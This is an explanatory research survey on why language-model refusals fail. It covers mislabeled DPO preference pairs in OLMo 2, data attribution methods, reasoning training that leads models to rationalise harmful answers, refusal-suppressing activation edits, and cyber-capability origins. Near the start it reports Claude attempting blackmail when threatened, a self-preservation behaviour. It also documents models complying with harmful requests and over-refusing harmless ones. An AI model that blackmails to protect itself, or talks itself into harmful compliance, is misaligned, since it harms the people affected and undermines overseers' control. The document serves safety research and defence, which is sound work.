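News coverage in May 2026 gave a simpler explanation. The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), and Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) also attributed the blackmail attempts to fictional stories online.

This reading came partly from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quotes a social media post in which the company names "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the original source of the behavior. In the same post, it says that post-training was making the behavior neither worse nor better. The article also reports that the safety training had not included agentic tool use.

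The two explanations are compatible. The model may have learned in pretraining to expect that a threatened AI will fight back, and safety training may have failed to replace that expectation in the settings where the model used tools. If either had been absent, there might have been much less blackmail. But the experiments on Claude don't support both explanations equally well. Two experiments, one that changed the AI's name and one that added stories about good AIs, suggest that expectations about AI characters matter. Neither experiment removed any science fiction, so neither shows that Claude learned those expectations from it. Kutasov and colleagues say only that science fiction was most likely the source.

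The removal experiment by Tice and colleagues offers some support for the headlines, though on a different and much smaller model. Filtering most discussion of AI out of the pretraining data reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent, so about two thirds of them remained. The filter removed far more than science fiction, including general discussion of AI, so the improvement can't be credited to the removal of stories about evil robots alone.

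Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. If so, removing such documents could make some later safety training less effective.

The explanation a developer accepts affects what they would do next. A developer who blames the stories might filter them out, and the filter used by Tice and colleagues flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs, at about 1 percent of the training text, cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent without removing anything. Adding them only during the last tenth of base-model training worked nearly as well, so a developer could try this on an existing model without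 repeating all of pretraining.

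## Refusals that fail because training rewarded compliance

Refusals can also fail because training rewarded compliance. The labels or scores responsible exist, unlike missing examples, but they can be hard to find among hundreds of thousands of others, especially if nobody put them there on purpose.

### How a wrong label weakens a refusal

Let r⁺ be the accepted response in a DPO pair and r⁻ the rejected one, and let π(r) be the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀(r) the probability before this stage began. Training compares how far the two responses have moved:

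m = β [log(π(r⁺)/π₀(r⁺)) − log(π(r⁻)/π₀(r⁻))].

The developer sets the constant β. The loss for the pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and it falls as m rises. Training therefore makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one, regardless of what they contain. If the accepted response helps with a harmful request and the rejected one declines, the update weakens the model's tendency to refuse.

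The size of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(m). At the start m is 0 for every pair, so a mislabeled pair has the same weight as a correct one, but later it may have more. Suppose the model has learned from correct pairs to refuse, and m is now 2 for a typical correct pair and −2 for a mislabeled one. The factors are then 0.12 and 0.88, so the mislabeled pair has about seven times the weight.

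Developers often use a language model to choose which response training should favor, and its instructions may not mention harm. For example, a grader might rate responses from 1 to 5 on honesty and instruction-following. If the request is harmful, a polite refusal might get 5 for honesty and 1 for instruction-following, while a full answer gets 5 for both. The grader would then choose the harmful answer even though it applied its rubric correctly.

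A reward model trained on such labels carries the error into reinforcement learning. Even with correct labels, it can misjudge unfamiliar settings, as Anthropic's preference model did with agentic cases. In 2024, OpenAI described rule-based rewards, which define the safety part of the reward through written rules. A language model checks whether each response fits short descriptions, such as "declines the request" or "is judgmental toward the user", and the result counts toward the reward. A developer can inspect and change such rules more easily than thousands of human labels, but the grader can still apply the wrong rule to an unfamiliar request.

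### A failed refusal in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a reward gap in the published training data of Ai2's OLMo 2. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests with or without a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but sometimes answered the ones with a formatting instruction.

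To measure this, they took 120 such requests from a collection of real user conversations and sampled 100 responses to each. GPT-5-mini rated every response from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and they counted responses that scored above 50 as harmful. A person who labeled 500 of the responses agreed with GPT-5-mini on 90.6 percent of them. Almost none of the SFT model's responses were harmful, compared with 7.63 percent of the DPO model's. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the rate after DPO was 25 percent.

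The average hides large differences between requests. In one example from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an article on the same study, the DPO model answered a request for false claims about a business competitor 95 percent of the time once the request included a word limit. Writing such claims takes no specialist knowledge, so the example is evidence about refusal but not about dangerous capability.

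The DPO data consisted of 378,341 preference pairs. To make them, Ai2 collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade each response against a rubric. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and Ai2 chose the rejected one at random from the rest. Nobody deliberately added examples of harmful compliance.

The two accounts differ on how the behavior was found. Xiao and Aranguri write that they found it by comparing test prompts with training pairs and grouping similar ones, without deciding in advance what to look for. But according to Goodfire, they first noticed it because the prompts had an unusual format, and they don't claim that grouping alone would have found it. The grouping did reveal a broader rise in harmful compliance, along with harmless changes such as longer greetings and more bold text. So there is better evidence that the method can trace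 a behavior to training data than that it can discover unknown failures on its own.

### Ranking the preference pairs

The method represents both the change in behavior and each training pair as a direction in the model's activations. Let ā(p, r) be the average activation at one layer over the tokens of response r, when the SFT model reads prompt p followed by r. For a prompt that the two checkpoints answer differently, let r₀ be the SFT model's response and r₁ the DPO model's response. The behavior-change vector is

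v_behavior = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀).

A preference pair d has a prompt p_d, an accepted response and a rejected response. Its datapoint vector is

v_d = ā(p_d, r⁺) − ā(p_d, r⁻).

The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

score(d) = (v_behavior · v_d) / (‖v_behavior‖ ‖v_d‖).

A high score means the pair pushes the model in the direction its behavior changed. In two dimensions, for example, a behavior-change vector of (3, 4) and a datapoint vector of (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses would reverse the datapoint vector and change the score to −0.96.

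Xiao and Aranguri had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that got a harmful response only from the DPO model and only with a formatting instruction. They averaged the 150 behavior-change vectors at layer 20 because a vector from one prompt would also reflect that prompt's subject.

As a check, they added the averaged vector to the SFT model's activations. Harmful responses rose from 0 to 29 percent for requests with a formatting instruction but barely changed for requests without one. The vector therefore seems to represent this behavior rather than a general willingness to comply.

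In the pairs with the highest scores, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused. The top five requests were for crude or sexual comedy and for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. The top-ranked prompts often contained detailed instructions about tone and format, which may be why a formatting instruction became a cue for compliance.

At the other end of the ranking, the accepted response was the refusal. For example, one of the five lowest-scoring pairs rewarded refusing to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. Training on this data therefore taught the model to decline some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. Whether a pair is mislabeled depends on the developer's policy, since some developers would allow the mocking poem.

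### Retraining on corrected data

To test whether the top-ranked pairs caused the behavior, Xiao and Aranguri either removed the top 30,000, about 8 percent of all pairs, or swapped the accepted and rejected responses in them. They then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They did the same with 30,000 random pairs. The mathematics score is the percentage of correct answers on the GSM8K benchmark, and the last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

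| Change to the data | Harmful responses | Mathematics score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 72.5% | 6.8% |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.67% | 72.0% | 8.8% |
| 30,000 top-ranked pairs removed | 2.86% | 72.9% | 9.2% |
| 30,000 random pairs swapped | 4.96% | 68.5% | 10.8% |
| 30,000 top-ranked pairs swapped | 1.66% | 68.2% | 11.2% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs cut harmful responses by 63 percent relative to the unchanged data, and swapping them cut harmful responses by 78 percent. Relative to the random changes, which are a fairer comparison, the reductions were 57 and 67 percent. This is good evidence that the pairs contributed to the failure, but it does not mean that all 30,000 had wrong labels or that they were the only cause.

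Swapping labels lowered mathematics scores by about 4 points whether the pairs were top-ranked or random, so the drop seems to come from reversing so many labels, not from correcting these particular ones. Over-refusal rose in all four retrained models, but the standard errors were nearly 2 points, so the smaller increases could be due to chance.

Surprisingly, even random swapping reduced harmful responses. Reversed labels may cancel part of what the model learned from DPO, both good and bad. Before DPO, the model almost never gave a harmful response, but it scored only 53.8 percent in mathematics and refused 14.4 percent of the harmless requests. Random swapping moved all three measures partway back toward those levels. Without a random control, an investigator who swapped the suspect pairs would have credited the whole improvement to finding the right ones.

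Xiao and Aranguri also compared their activation method with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One used GPT-5-mini to rate how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The other, LESS, compares gradients, as influence functions do, but without the Hessian. When they removed only 3,000 pairs, 3.48 percent of responses were harmful with the toxicity ratings and 3.75 percent with LESS, compared with 5.13 percent with the activation method. When they removed 30,000, the activation method did best and LESS worsened to 5.78 percent.

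The published error margins understate the uncertainty in these comparisons because they reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs left harmful response rates of 6.78, 8.18 and 6.67 percent, so differences of a percentage point or more may be noise. The methods differ more clearly in cost. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the activation method once the vector existed, $320 with LESS and $500 with the toxicity ratings.

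### Removing whole sources

Because Ai2 recorded which model wrote each response, Xiao and Aranguri could also check whether some of the 20 models had contributed disproportionately many suspect pairs. For each ranking, they found the four models with the largest share of accepted responses among the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from any of them.

This reduced harmful responses to 2.33 percent with the main activation ranking. The best result, 1.17 percent, came from a variant that compared each pair with the 150 behavior-change vectors separately and kept the highest score. That variant used four models: two versions of InternLM 2.5, Gemma 2 27B, and GPT-4o, which had also graded the responses. The mathematics score did not fall.

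This is much less selective than removing 30,000 pairs. The four models wrote the accepted response in 92,622 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset. Even the most over-represented model had only 1.4 percent of its accepted responses in the top 3,000, compared with 0.8 percent for the dataset as a whole, so nearly all the removed pairs were outside the suspect group.

Each ranking also gave a different set of four models to remove, and removing any of these sets reduced harmful responses. The set based on toxicity ratings contained four smaller sources with no overlap, and removing those left 3.03 percent. Without a test that removes four models chosen at random, it is hard to tell how much the choice of models mattered. This uncertainty may not matter much to a developer who wants a safer model, but the removal of individual pairs is more informative for an investigator who wants to know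 why the refusals failed.

The retraining experiments cover one harmful behavior in one model family. Xiao and Aranguri also applied the grouping method to OLMo 3 and found a set of harmful role-play requests for which the rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3 percent after SFT to 70.0 percent after DPO. They did not retrain OLMo 3 to confirm the cause.

### Other ways to trace the training signal

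Other researchers published related methods in 2026 and checked at least some of their results by retraining models, though these checks did not always involve refusals. The method in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why comparing activations works. It replaces the log-probability of one particular answer in the influence formula with f = v · a(x), where a(x) is the model's activation on a test prompt x and v is a direction that represents a trait, such as sycophancy. The result therefore depends less on the wording of a single answer.

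They then simplify the formula by ignoring the curvature of the loss and the way each prompt's activations depend on the parameters. What remains is approximately proportional to

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where x is now a training prompt, y is the training response and y′ is the response the model would already give. This is nearly the score that Xiao and Aranguri use, except that they divide by the lengths of the vectors and have a rejected response in place of y′. Their ranking can therefore be seen as a rough influence estimate that skips the expensive parts.

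Kowal and colleagues needed 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples with Concept Influence and 57 seconds with the simplest shortcut, which also drops y′. They tested the rankings on fine-tuning data that was half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Retraining without the highest-ranked examples lowered the models' scores for "evil" answers. The simplest shortcut sometimes failed when the bad examples were mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like the behavior they cause. None of these tests measured refusals of harmful requests.

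In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues looked for harmless-looking SFT examples that weaken safety in Tulu 3, an open post-training dataset with 939,343 SFT examples. For each example, they computed the gradient in the last four blocks of a small model and compared it with the gradients from 43,469 unsafe responses in another dataset. They removed the 20 percent of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses and called the rest SafeTulu.

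They then trained three other models on the full data, on SafeTulu and on the data left after a language model removed the 20 percent it rated least safe. The table gives the success rate of an automated attack on each model, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Full data | Filtered by a language model | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
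| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

SafeTulu also did better than random removal, and the models mostly kept their other abilities. Removing examples whose text was judged unsafe had almost no effect, which suggests that the damage came from something else. Reddy and colleagues found that failed calls to software tools, arithmetic word problems and simple coding tasks were more common among the removed examples. They suggest that direct answers to simple requests may reinforce a habit of complying immediately, but they have not tested this by removing only those examples.

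The experiment shows that certain data made refusals easier to break under attack, but unlike the OLMo 2 case, it does not trace a particular failed refusal to particular examples. Between 30 and 41 percent of attacks still succeeded, so most of the weakness came from data that the filter missed or from elsewhere.

A training set can also teach a model to respond to the wrong feature of a request. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) describes TURF, a tool that looks for such features. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training request and ten of every response. Given a bad response, TURF picks the description that best captures what went wrong and finds the 1,000 training responses with the most similar descriptions. It then counts the features of the requests paired with those responses and selects the most common one that the failing request also has.

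A model trained on Tulu 3, for instance, wrote unnecessary code when users phrased ordinary questions formally. TURF found formal vocabulary in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 percent of those uses came from one coding dataset.

Murray and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by retraining, but on a different failure. About 250 examples taught the model to correct false claims about inventors, and the model then began to deny true ones. Removing those examples, or adding examples that confirmed true claims, reduced the error. Murray and colleagues did not use TURF on a failed refusal, and TURF covers only SFT data. The approach would still suit a case like OLMo 2, where a harmless feature of the request determined whether the model refused.

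Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features that people can try to label, and selected 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless requests. If X holds the feature values for a set of requests and Y the log-probabilities that the model begins its reply with "I can't", the weights

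W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

describe how each feature relates to refusal. The constant λ keeps the weights from becoming too large, and I is the identity matrix. They then simulated one training step on a single example and calculated how W would change.

This can expose side effects that the training example doesn't show. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog also strengthened the link between refusal and questions about religious and ethnic groups. But the weights were only 64 to 70 percent accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse, in one case less than 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. They are therefore a rough approximation of the model, and the method explains that approximation better than it explains the model itself.

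Habibi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the published rates imply that refusals of harmful requests rose from 74 to 97, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 4 to 38. When they left out the examples whose effects human reviewers judged to be misdirected, the model refused 96 harmful and 28 harmless requests. Removing examples automatically, without the reviewers, helped much less, and the model still refused 36 harmless requests.

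Overall accuracy was 84.0 percent after the reviewed removal, compared with 79.5 percent after fine-tuning on the full set and 85.0 percent before any fine-tuning. The 4.5-point gain is nine responses from a single training run, and there was no random removal for comparison. The OLMo 2 results show that a random change to the data can have a noticeable effect by itself.

### Reasoning training with no safety term

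Refusals can also weaken when every label is correct and every training request is harmless. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a program typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model can earn the same reward whether it declines all harmful requests or answers them all. Developers may add a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, but they calculate it on answers to the mathematics problems, so it protects refusals only indirectly.

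*Self-Jailbreaking* measured the effect in models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had gone through reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics, science and code. The models gave harmful answers to under 5 percent of the StrongREJECT requests before that training and to between 60 and 95 percent afterwards. These figures include mildly harmful answers, because both measurements used a low threshold of 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5.

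The problem appeared in models trained on written solutions, in models trained only with reinforcement learning and in one trained with both. Imitating someone else's unsafe reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. When asked whether the same requests were safe, they labeled 95 to 99 percent of them unsafe. Many produced reasoning that justified answering anyway, often by reframing the request as benign, and in more than 85 percent of those cases the reasoning also identified the request as harmful or illegal.

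These excuses are probably only part of the cause, because they appeared in only about 20 to 60 percent of the harmful answers. In one model, s1.1-7B, the activations leaned toward compliance at the end of the request, before any reasoning had begun. The activations of the model it was built from leaned strongly toward refusal at that point. Reasoning training seems to have made s1.1-7B more compliant in general.

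Searching the training data would not have revealed the problem or turned up mislabeled examples to correct. The s1.1 models were trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples, and the researchers found that none contained phrases typical of the excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical".

Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety, which the reasoning stage had lacked, raised the refusal rate of s1.1-7B above 95 percent on safety benchmarks and preserved its reasoning performance. The failure counts as a reward gap because training did not penalize harmful compliance, but it also resembles a coverage gap because the reasoning stage contained no harmful requests. Either way, the repair is to include such requests and reward refusing them. In OLMo 2, by contrast, adding refusals would have left thousands of pairs in the data that still rewarded compliance.

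## Capabilities learned after pretraining and refusals learned before post-training

The reasoning training that weakened refusals in these models was meant to make them better at hard problems. Post-training can add capability as well as shape refusals, and some models decline harmful requests before any post-training. An investigator who relies on the assumption that capability comes from pretraining and refusal from post-training may therefore search the wrong data, though it is a useful first guess.

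### Skills from specialist text, practice and tools

Mid-training is the mildest exception, because the model still learns by predicting text. But this short phase can supply most of a model's training text on a subject. *Deep Ignorance* used 500 billion tokens of general text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training text. If a subject made up 0.1 percent of the general text and 2 percent of the mid-training text, the model would train on 0.5 billion tokens about it in the general text and 1 billion in mid-training, so two thirds of the text on that subject would come from the last eleventh of the run. A developer who kept the checkpoint from before mid-training could repeat only that phase without the specialist text, using about a tenth of the compute needed to repeat the whole run.

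Reinforcement learning is a larger exception to the rule, because the model learns largely from its own attempts at a task. It may learn to test a guess before acting on it, or to change its approach after an error, even if no document describes that sequence of steps. A search of the pretraining corpus would then not find the sequence, and influence scores computed on the base model would not cover this stage of training.

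Reinforcement learning may also just make an existing skill more reliable. To check this, evaluators can give the earlier checkpoint many attempts at the same task. If it succeeds 5 times in 1,000 and the later checkpoint succeeds 600 times, the skill was already there but rarely appeared. If the earlier checkpoint never succeeds, training may have created the skill, although 1,000 failures don't rule out a success rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

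Tools and retrieved text can add abilities without any training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use hazardous facts when the prompt included them. A model that can run a program and see the result may also use trial and error to solve a problem that it couldn't solve in a single answer.

### Where developers say the cyber skills came from

Developers have said more about the origin of dangerous skills in computer security than in any other subject. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic released in April 2026 to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. The company's researchers write that they did not explicitly train the model to have its security skills, which they call "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

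An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

Mythos Preview found flaws that nobody had reported, so it can't have been repeating published reports of them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model also had no internet access during this work. It did have the software's source code and could run the software to test for suspected flaws, so the result depended on tools as well as training. It may still have learned about similar flaws from reports on other software.

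Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's judgment, not an experimental result. A model that was never explicitly trained to write exploits can still have been pretrained on a great deal of text about security. Reinforcement learning may also have trained it to find and fix bugs, a skill close to writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the improvements that make the model better at repairing vulnerabilities also make it better at exploiting them.

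OpenAI took a different approach with GPT‑5.3‑Codex, released two months earlier. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as the first model the company directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. The announcement includes these scores, in percent, for the new model and two predecessors.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security challenges | 67.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
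| Work in a command-line terminal | 62.2 | 64.0 | 77.3 |
| Use of a desktop computer | 37.9 | 38.2 | 64.7 |
| Software engineering | 55.6 | 56.4 | 56.8 |

GPT-5.3-Codex gained about 10 points on the security challenges, but it gained even more on terminal and desktop tasks, which training on vulnerabilities would not obviously improve. The scores therefore don't show how much of the security gain came from that training. To measure this, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of the model that differed only in whether they received it.

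The middle column also shows a problem with the opposite explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes the model as a version of GPT-5.2 further optimized for coding, with significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities. But the model scored no higher than GPT-5.2 on these security challenges. Either the extra coding training helped with security work that this benchmark doesn't measure, or it helped less than the announcement suggests.

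Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives the best support for Anthropic's view that security skills can grow without targeted training. The software developer Willison quotes the company as saying that it intentionally avoided training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially on them. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4 percent of the time in one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model. But it produced working exploits for only 4 challenges, while Mythos 5 did so for 13.

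Skill at finding flaws and skill at exploiting them can develop at different rates. If Mythos 5 was trained on cyber tasks, that could explain why it was so far ahead at exploitation, but so could a difference in general ability.

Anthropic also tried to reduce these skills while training Opus 4.7. The technology news site ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Opus 4.7 was less capable at security work than Mythos Preview, but this doesn't show that the efforts worked, because a generally weaker model would have been less capable anyway. Measuring their effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without them.

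### What is left to trace

If a security skill grew out of general coding ability, removing every hacking document from the training data might not eliminate it. An investigator could still test which stage and kinds of practice produced the skill by running the same security tasks on the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning, then repeating reinforcement learning without one group of tasks, such as debugging.

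Suppose leaving out the debugging tasks halves the model's success at writing exploits. If its success at ordinary repairs also halves, the developer has found a source of the dangerous skill but can't remove it without damaging the product. If its success at repairs hardly falls, leaving out those tasks may be worthwhile. The developer should give the model trained without them an equal amount of other practice, because otherwise a drop might just reflect less training overall.

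Facts and methods may also come from different places. A model might learn from manuals in pretraining how an operating system manages memory, learn in reinforcement learning to work steadily through a large program, and read the particular program at the time of the request.

### Base models that refuse

Models do not always learn to refuse in post-training, because base models also decline some harmful requests. In tests from 2024, three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused an average of 48 percent of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90 percent for the chat models built from them. The tests counted refusals by looking for common refusal phrases at the start of each response, so the percentages are approximate.

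A base model can refuse without having been taught a policy, because a refusal is a likely continuation when a harmful request appears in what looks like a conversation with an assistant. Online text also contains many apologies from people who can't help because they don't know how. Small changes in how the request is presented can therefore alter the refusal rate considerably.

To compare the mechanisms behind the refusals, the researchers in the 2024 experiments also calculated a refusal direction for each base model and its chat version. Strengthening either direction made the base models refuse over 88 percent of the harmful requests. Suppressing either one almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. In these two families, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base models already had.

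The results differed for LLaMA 1, whose base version refused about half of the requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Strengthening the directions still made the base model refuse, but suppressing the directions did not remove the refusals it already gave. Fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism more in this family. LLaMA 1 was also a weak model that sometimes repeated the request, so some of its refusals may have been failures to follow the conversation.

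One objection to these findings is that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, when the web already contained many chatbot conversations. If the pretraining data included those conversations, the base models were trained on many examples of chatbots refusing requests. The label "base model" may also be misleading. The developers of Qwen2, the next generation, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in pretraining, and they may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data.

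LLaMA 1's refusals weaken the objection, because its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public, also refused 13 percent of harmful requests in a simple conversation format. Chatbot transcripts therefore can't explain every refusal by a base model. They could still explain why the refusals of Qwen and Gemma resembled those of finished chatbots, and why the same direction controlled both. A direct test would be to pretrain the same model with and without the transcripts.

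### Refusal across open checkpoints in 2026

More recent work on Ai2's OLMo models fits the usual rule better. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tested five checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on 60 harmful requests. The base model refused few of them, while the SFT checkpoint and the three later ones refused nearly all. The refusal direction stayed much the same from SFT onward, but suppressing it removed fewer refusals in the SFT checkpoint than in those after DPO or reinforcement learning. Labunets cautions that the stages differ in data and objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

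Size alone can't explain why this base model rarely refused, because Qwen 1.5 0.5B was even smaller and refused more often. The difference may come from the pretraining data, but it may also come from the requests, the conversation format or how refusals were counted. Labunets used a language model to identify refusals, whereas the 2024 tests used phrase matching.

Reblitz-Richardson found low similarity between the refusal directions of the base and post-trained OLMo 3 7B, but it was still about twice the upper limit for chance, so the base model had a weak forerunner of the post-trained model's refusal mechanism. Further pretraining made this forerunner more stable but did not make it more like that mechanism.

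These findings are compatible with the results for Qwen and Gemma, because Reblitz-Richardson compared directions and did not count how often the OLMo base model refused, and a model can refuse through more than one mechanism. Together, the experiments suggest that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism in some families and built most of a new one in others. An investigator should test the base model before assuming that a refusal, or a weakness in it, began in post-training.

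### Putting safety lessons into pretraining

Developers can also teach refusal during pretraining on purpose. Safety Pretraining does this with several changes to the data, and its developers released versions of the small model SmolLM2 1.7B trained with different combinations of these changes. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested which versions still refused after an edit designed to suppress refusals while a model runs. The edit needs no further training, but the user must be able to change the model's internal activations.

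They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the edit and used ChatGPT-5 to identify refusals. The table gives the results for harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Refusals after the edit |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Fell |
| Only text rated safe | Fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text | Fell sharply from the highest starting level |
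| The same, plus tags marking harmful content | Stayed high, with only a small change |
| The same rewritten text, plus example refusals | Fell less than without the refusals |
| All of these ingredients | Stayed high, with the smallest change |

The model in the third row had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests before the edit but answered many of them afterwards, so a refusal rate alone is a poor guide to how long refusals will last. Adding tags made its refusals much harder to suppress. Agnihotri and colleagues think the tags and the other ingredients spread information about safety across more of the model's activations, so that one edit can't remove it all, but they did not measure this directly.

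They also conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile, but none of the versions they list used refusals alone. The version with example refusals also had filtered and rewritten text, and adding the refusals made it more resistant. The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining these methods than for any claim about refusals alone.

With 50 harmful requests per model, small differences could be due to chance. Qwen3, a comparison model, lost no refusals under the edit, so Safety Pretraining isn't the only way to resist it. The results also don't show whether the refusals would survive further fine-tuning, which changes a model in other ways. But they show that pretraining choices can affect whether a refusal holds much later, even if the model's refusal rate looks good at first.

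### Why the blame has no fixed shares

When earlier and later training both affect the outcome, there may be no single answer to how much of the harm to blame on each. To illustrate why, in an invented example, a developer trains four models, one for each combination of pretraining with or without hazardous text and post-training with or without safety examples. The table gives each model's expected harm per 100 requests, counting each fully useful harmful answer as 1.

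| | No safety examples | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text present | 60 | 15 |
| Hazardous text absent | 12 | 3 |

Each of these numbers is (1 − r) × q, where r is the refusal rate and q is answer quality. Removing the hazardous text lowers q from 0.60 to 0.12, and adding safety examples raises r from 0 to 0.75.

Removing the hazardous text and adding the safety examples together reduce harm from 60 to 3, a fall of 57. If the developer removes the text first, harm falls by 48, and the safety examples reduce it by another 9. If the developer adds the safety examples first, harm falls by 45, and removing the text reduces it by another 12. Removing the text therefore accounts for 84 percent of the reduction in the first order and 21 percent in the second, although both calculations use the same four models.

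One way to assign a single number to each factor is to average its effect over the two orders, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value. This gives 30 points to the text and 27 to the safety examples. These add up to 57, but 30 is not the effect of removing the text from any of the four models, so promising that reduction to someone deciding whether to pay for a new pretraining run would be misleading.

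Proportions work better here, since removing the text cuts harm by 80 percent in either column and adding safety examples cuts it by 75 percent in either row. But they work only because the example assumes that pretraining data doesn't affect how well the model learns to refuse. If a model without the hazardous text were worse at recognizing dangerous requests, the same safety examples might raise its refusal rate only to 0.50. The last cell would then be 6 instead of 3. Removing the text would cut harm by 80 percent without safety examples but by 60 percent with them, so even the proportions would depend on the order.

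Real training stages can interact in this way. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, filtering made later refusal training more effective, which is an interaction in the opposite direction. Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AIs, and the effect of those documents changed direction after post-training.

A developer can usually compare the changes still available instead of dividing the blame. If the current model was trained on both the hazardous text and the safety examples, it starts at 15. The developer can compare the 3 or 6 expected from removing the text with the result of improving the refusals, and weigh the cost and side effects of each.

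Whether the model could give a useful answer and whether it would decline are separate questions, whichever training stages produced the skill and the refusal. The policy can change while the capability stays the same. Anthropic says that Opus 5's safeguards match those of another of its models, Claude Fable 5, except that they now allow all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. Answering such a request correctly takes the same skill as before, but a correct answer no longer counts as a failure.

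## Mistaken fixes when the two causes are confused

A developer who misreads the cause of a harmful answer can choose a fix that leaves the failure in place or makes it worse. The most expensive such mistake is removing text from pretraining because a model failed to refuse.

### Removing pretraining text to repair a refusal

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that if a model helps users write threats, removing threatening text from its training data can backfire.

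Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built the models whose refusals Agnihotri and colleagues later tried to suppress. They scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5 and pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. All the models then had the same kind of post-training, which included refusals. After this, a model with standard pretraining and one with the full set of safety changes both answered almost no harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals, and tested them again.

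| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text, plus rewritten versions of text with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text with scores of 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on that text | 20.0% |

The rewritten versions presented the same subject differently. For instance, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Tagging harmful passages during pretraining, and steering the model away from the tag as it wrote, lowered the rate to about 8 percent.

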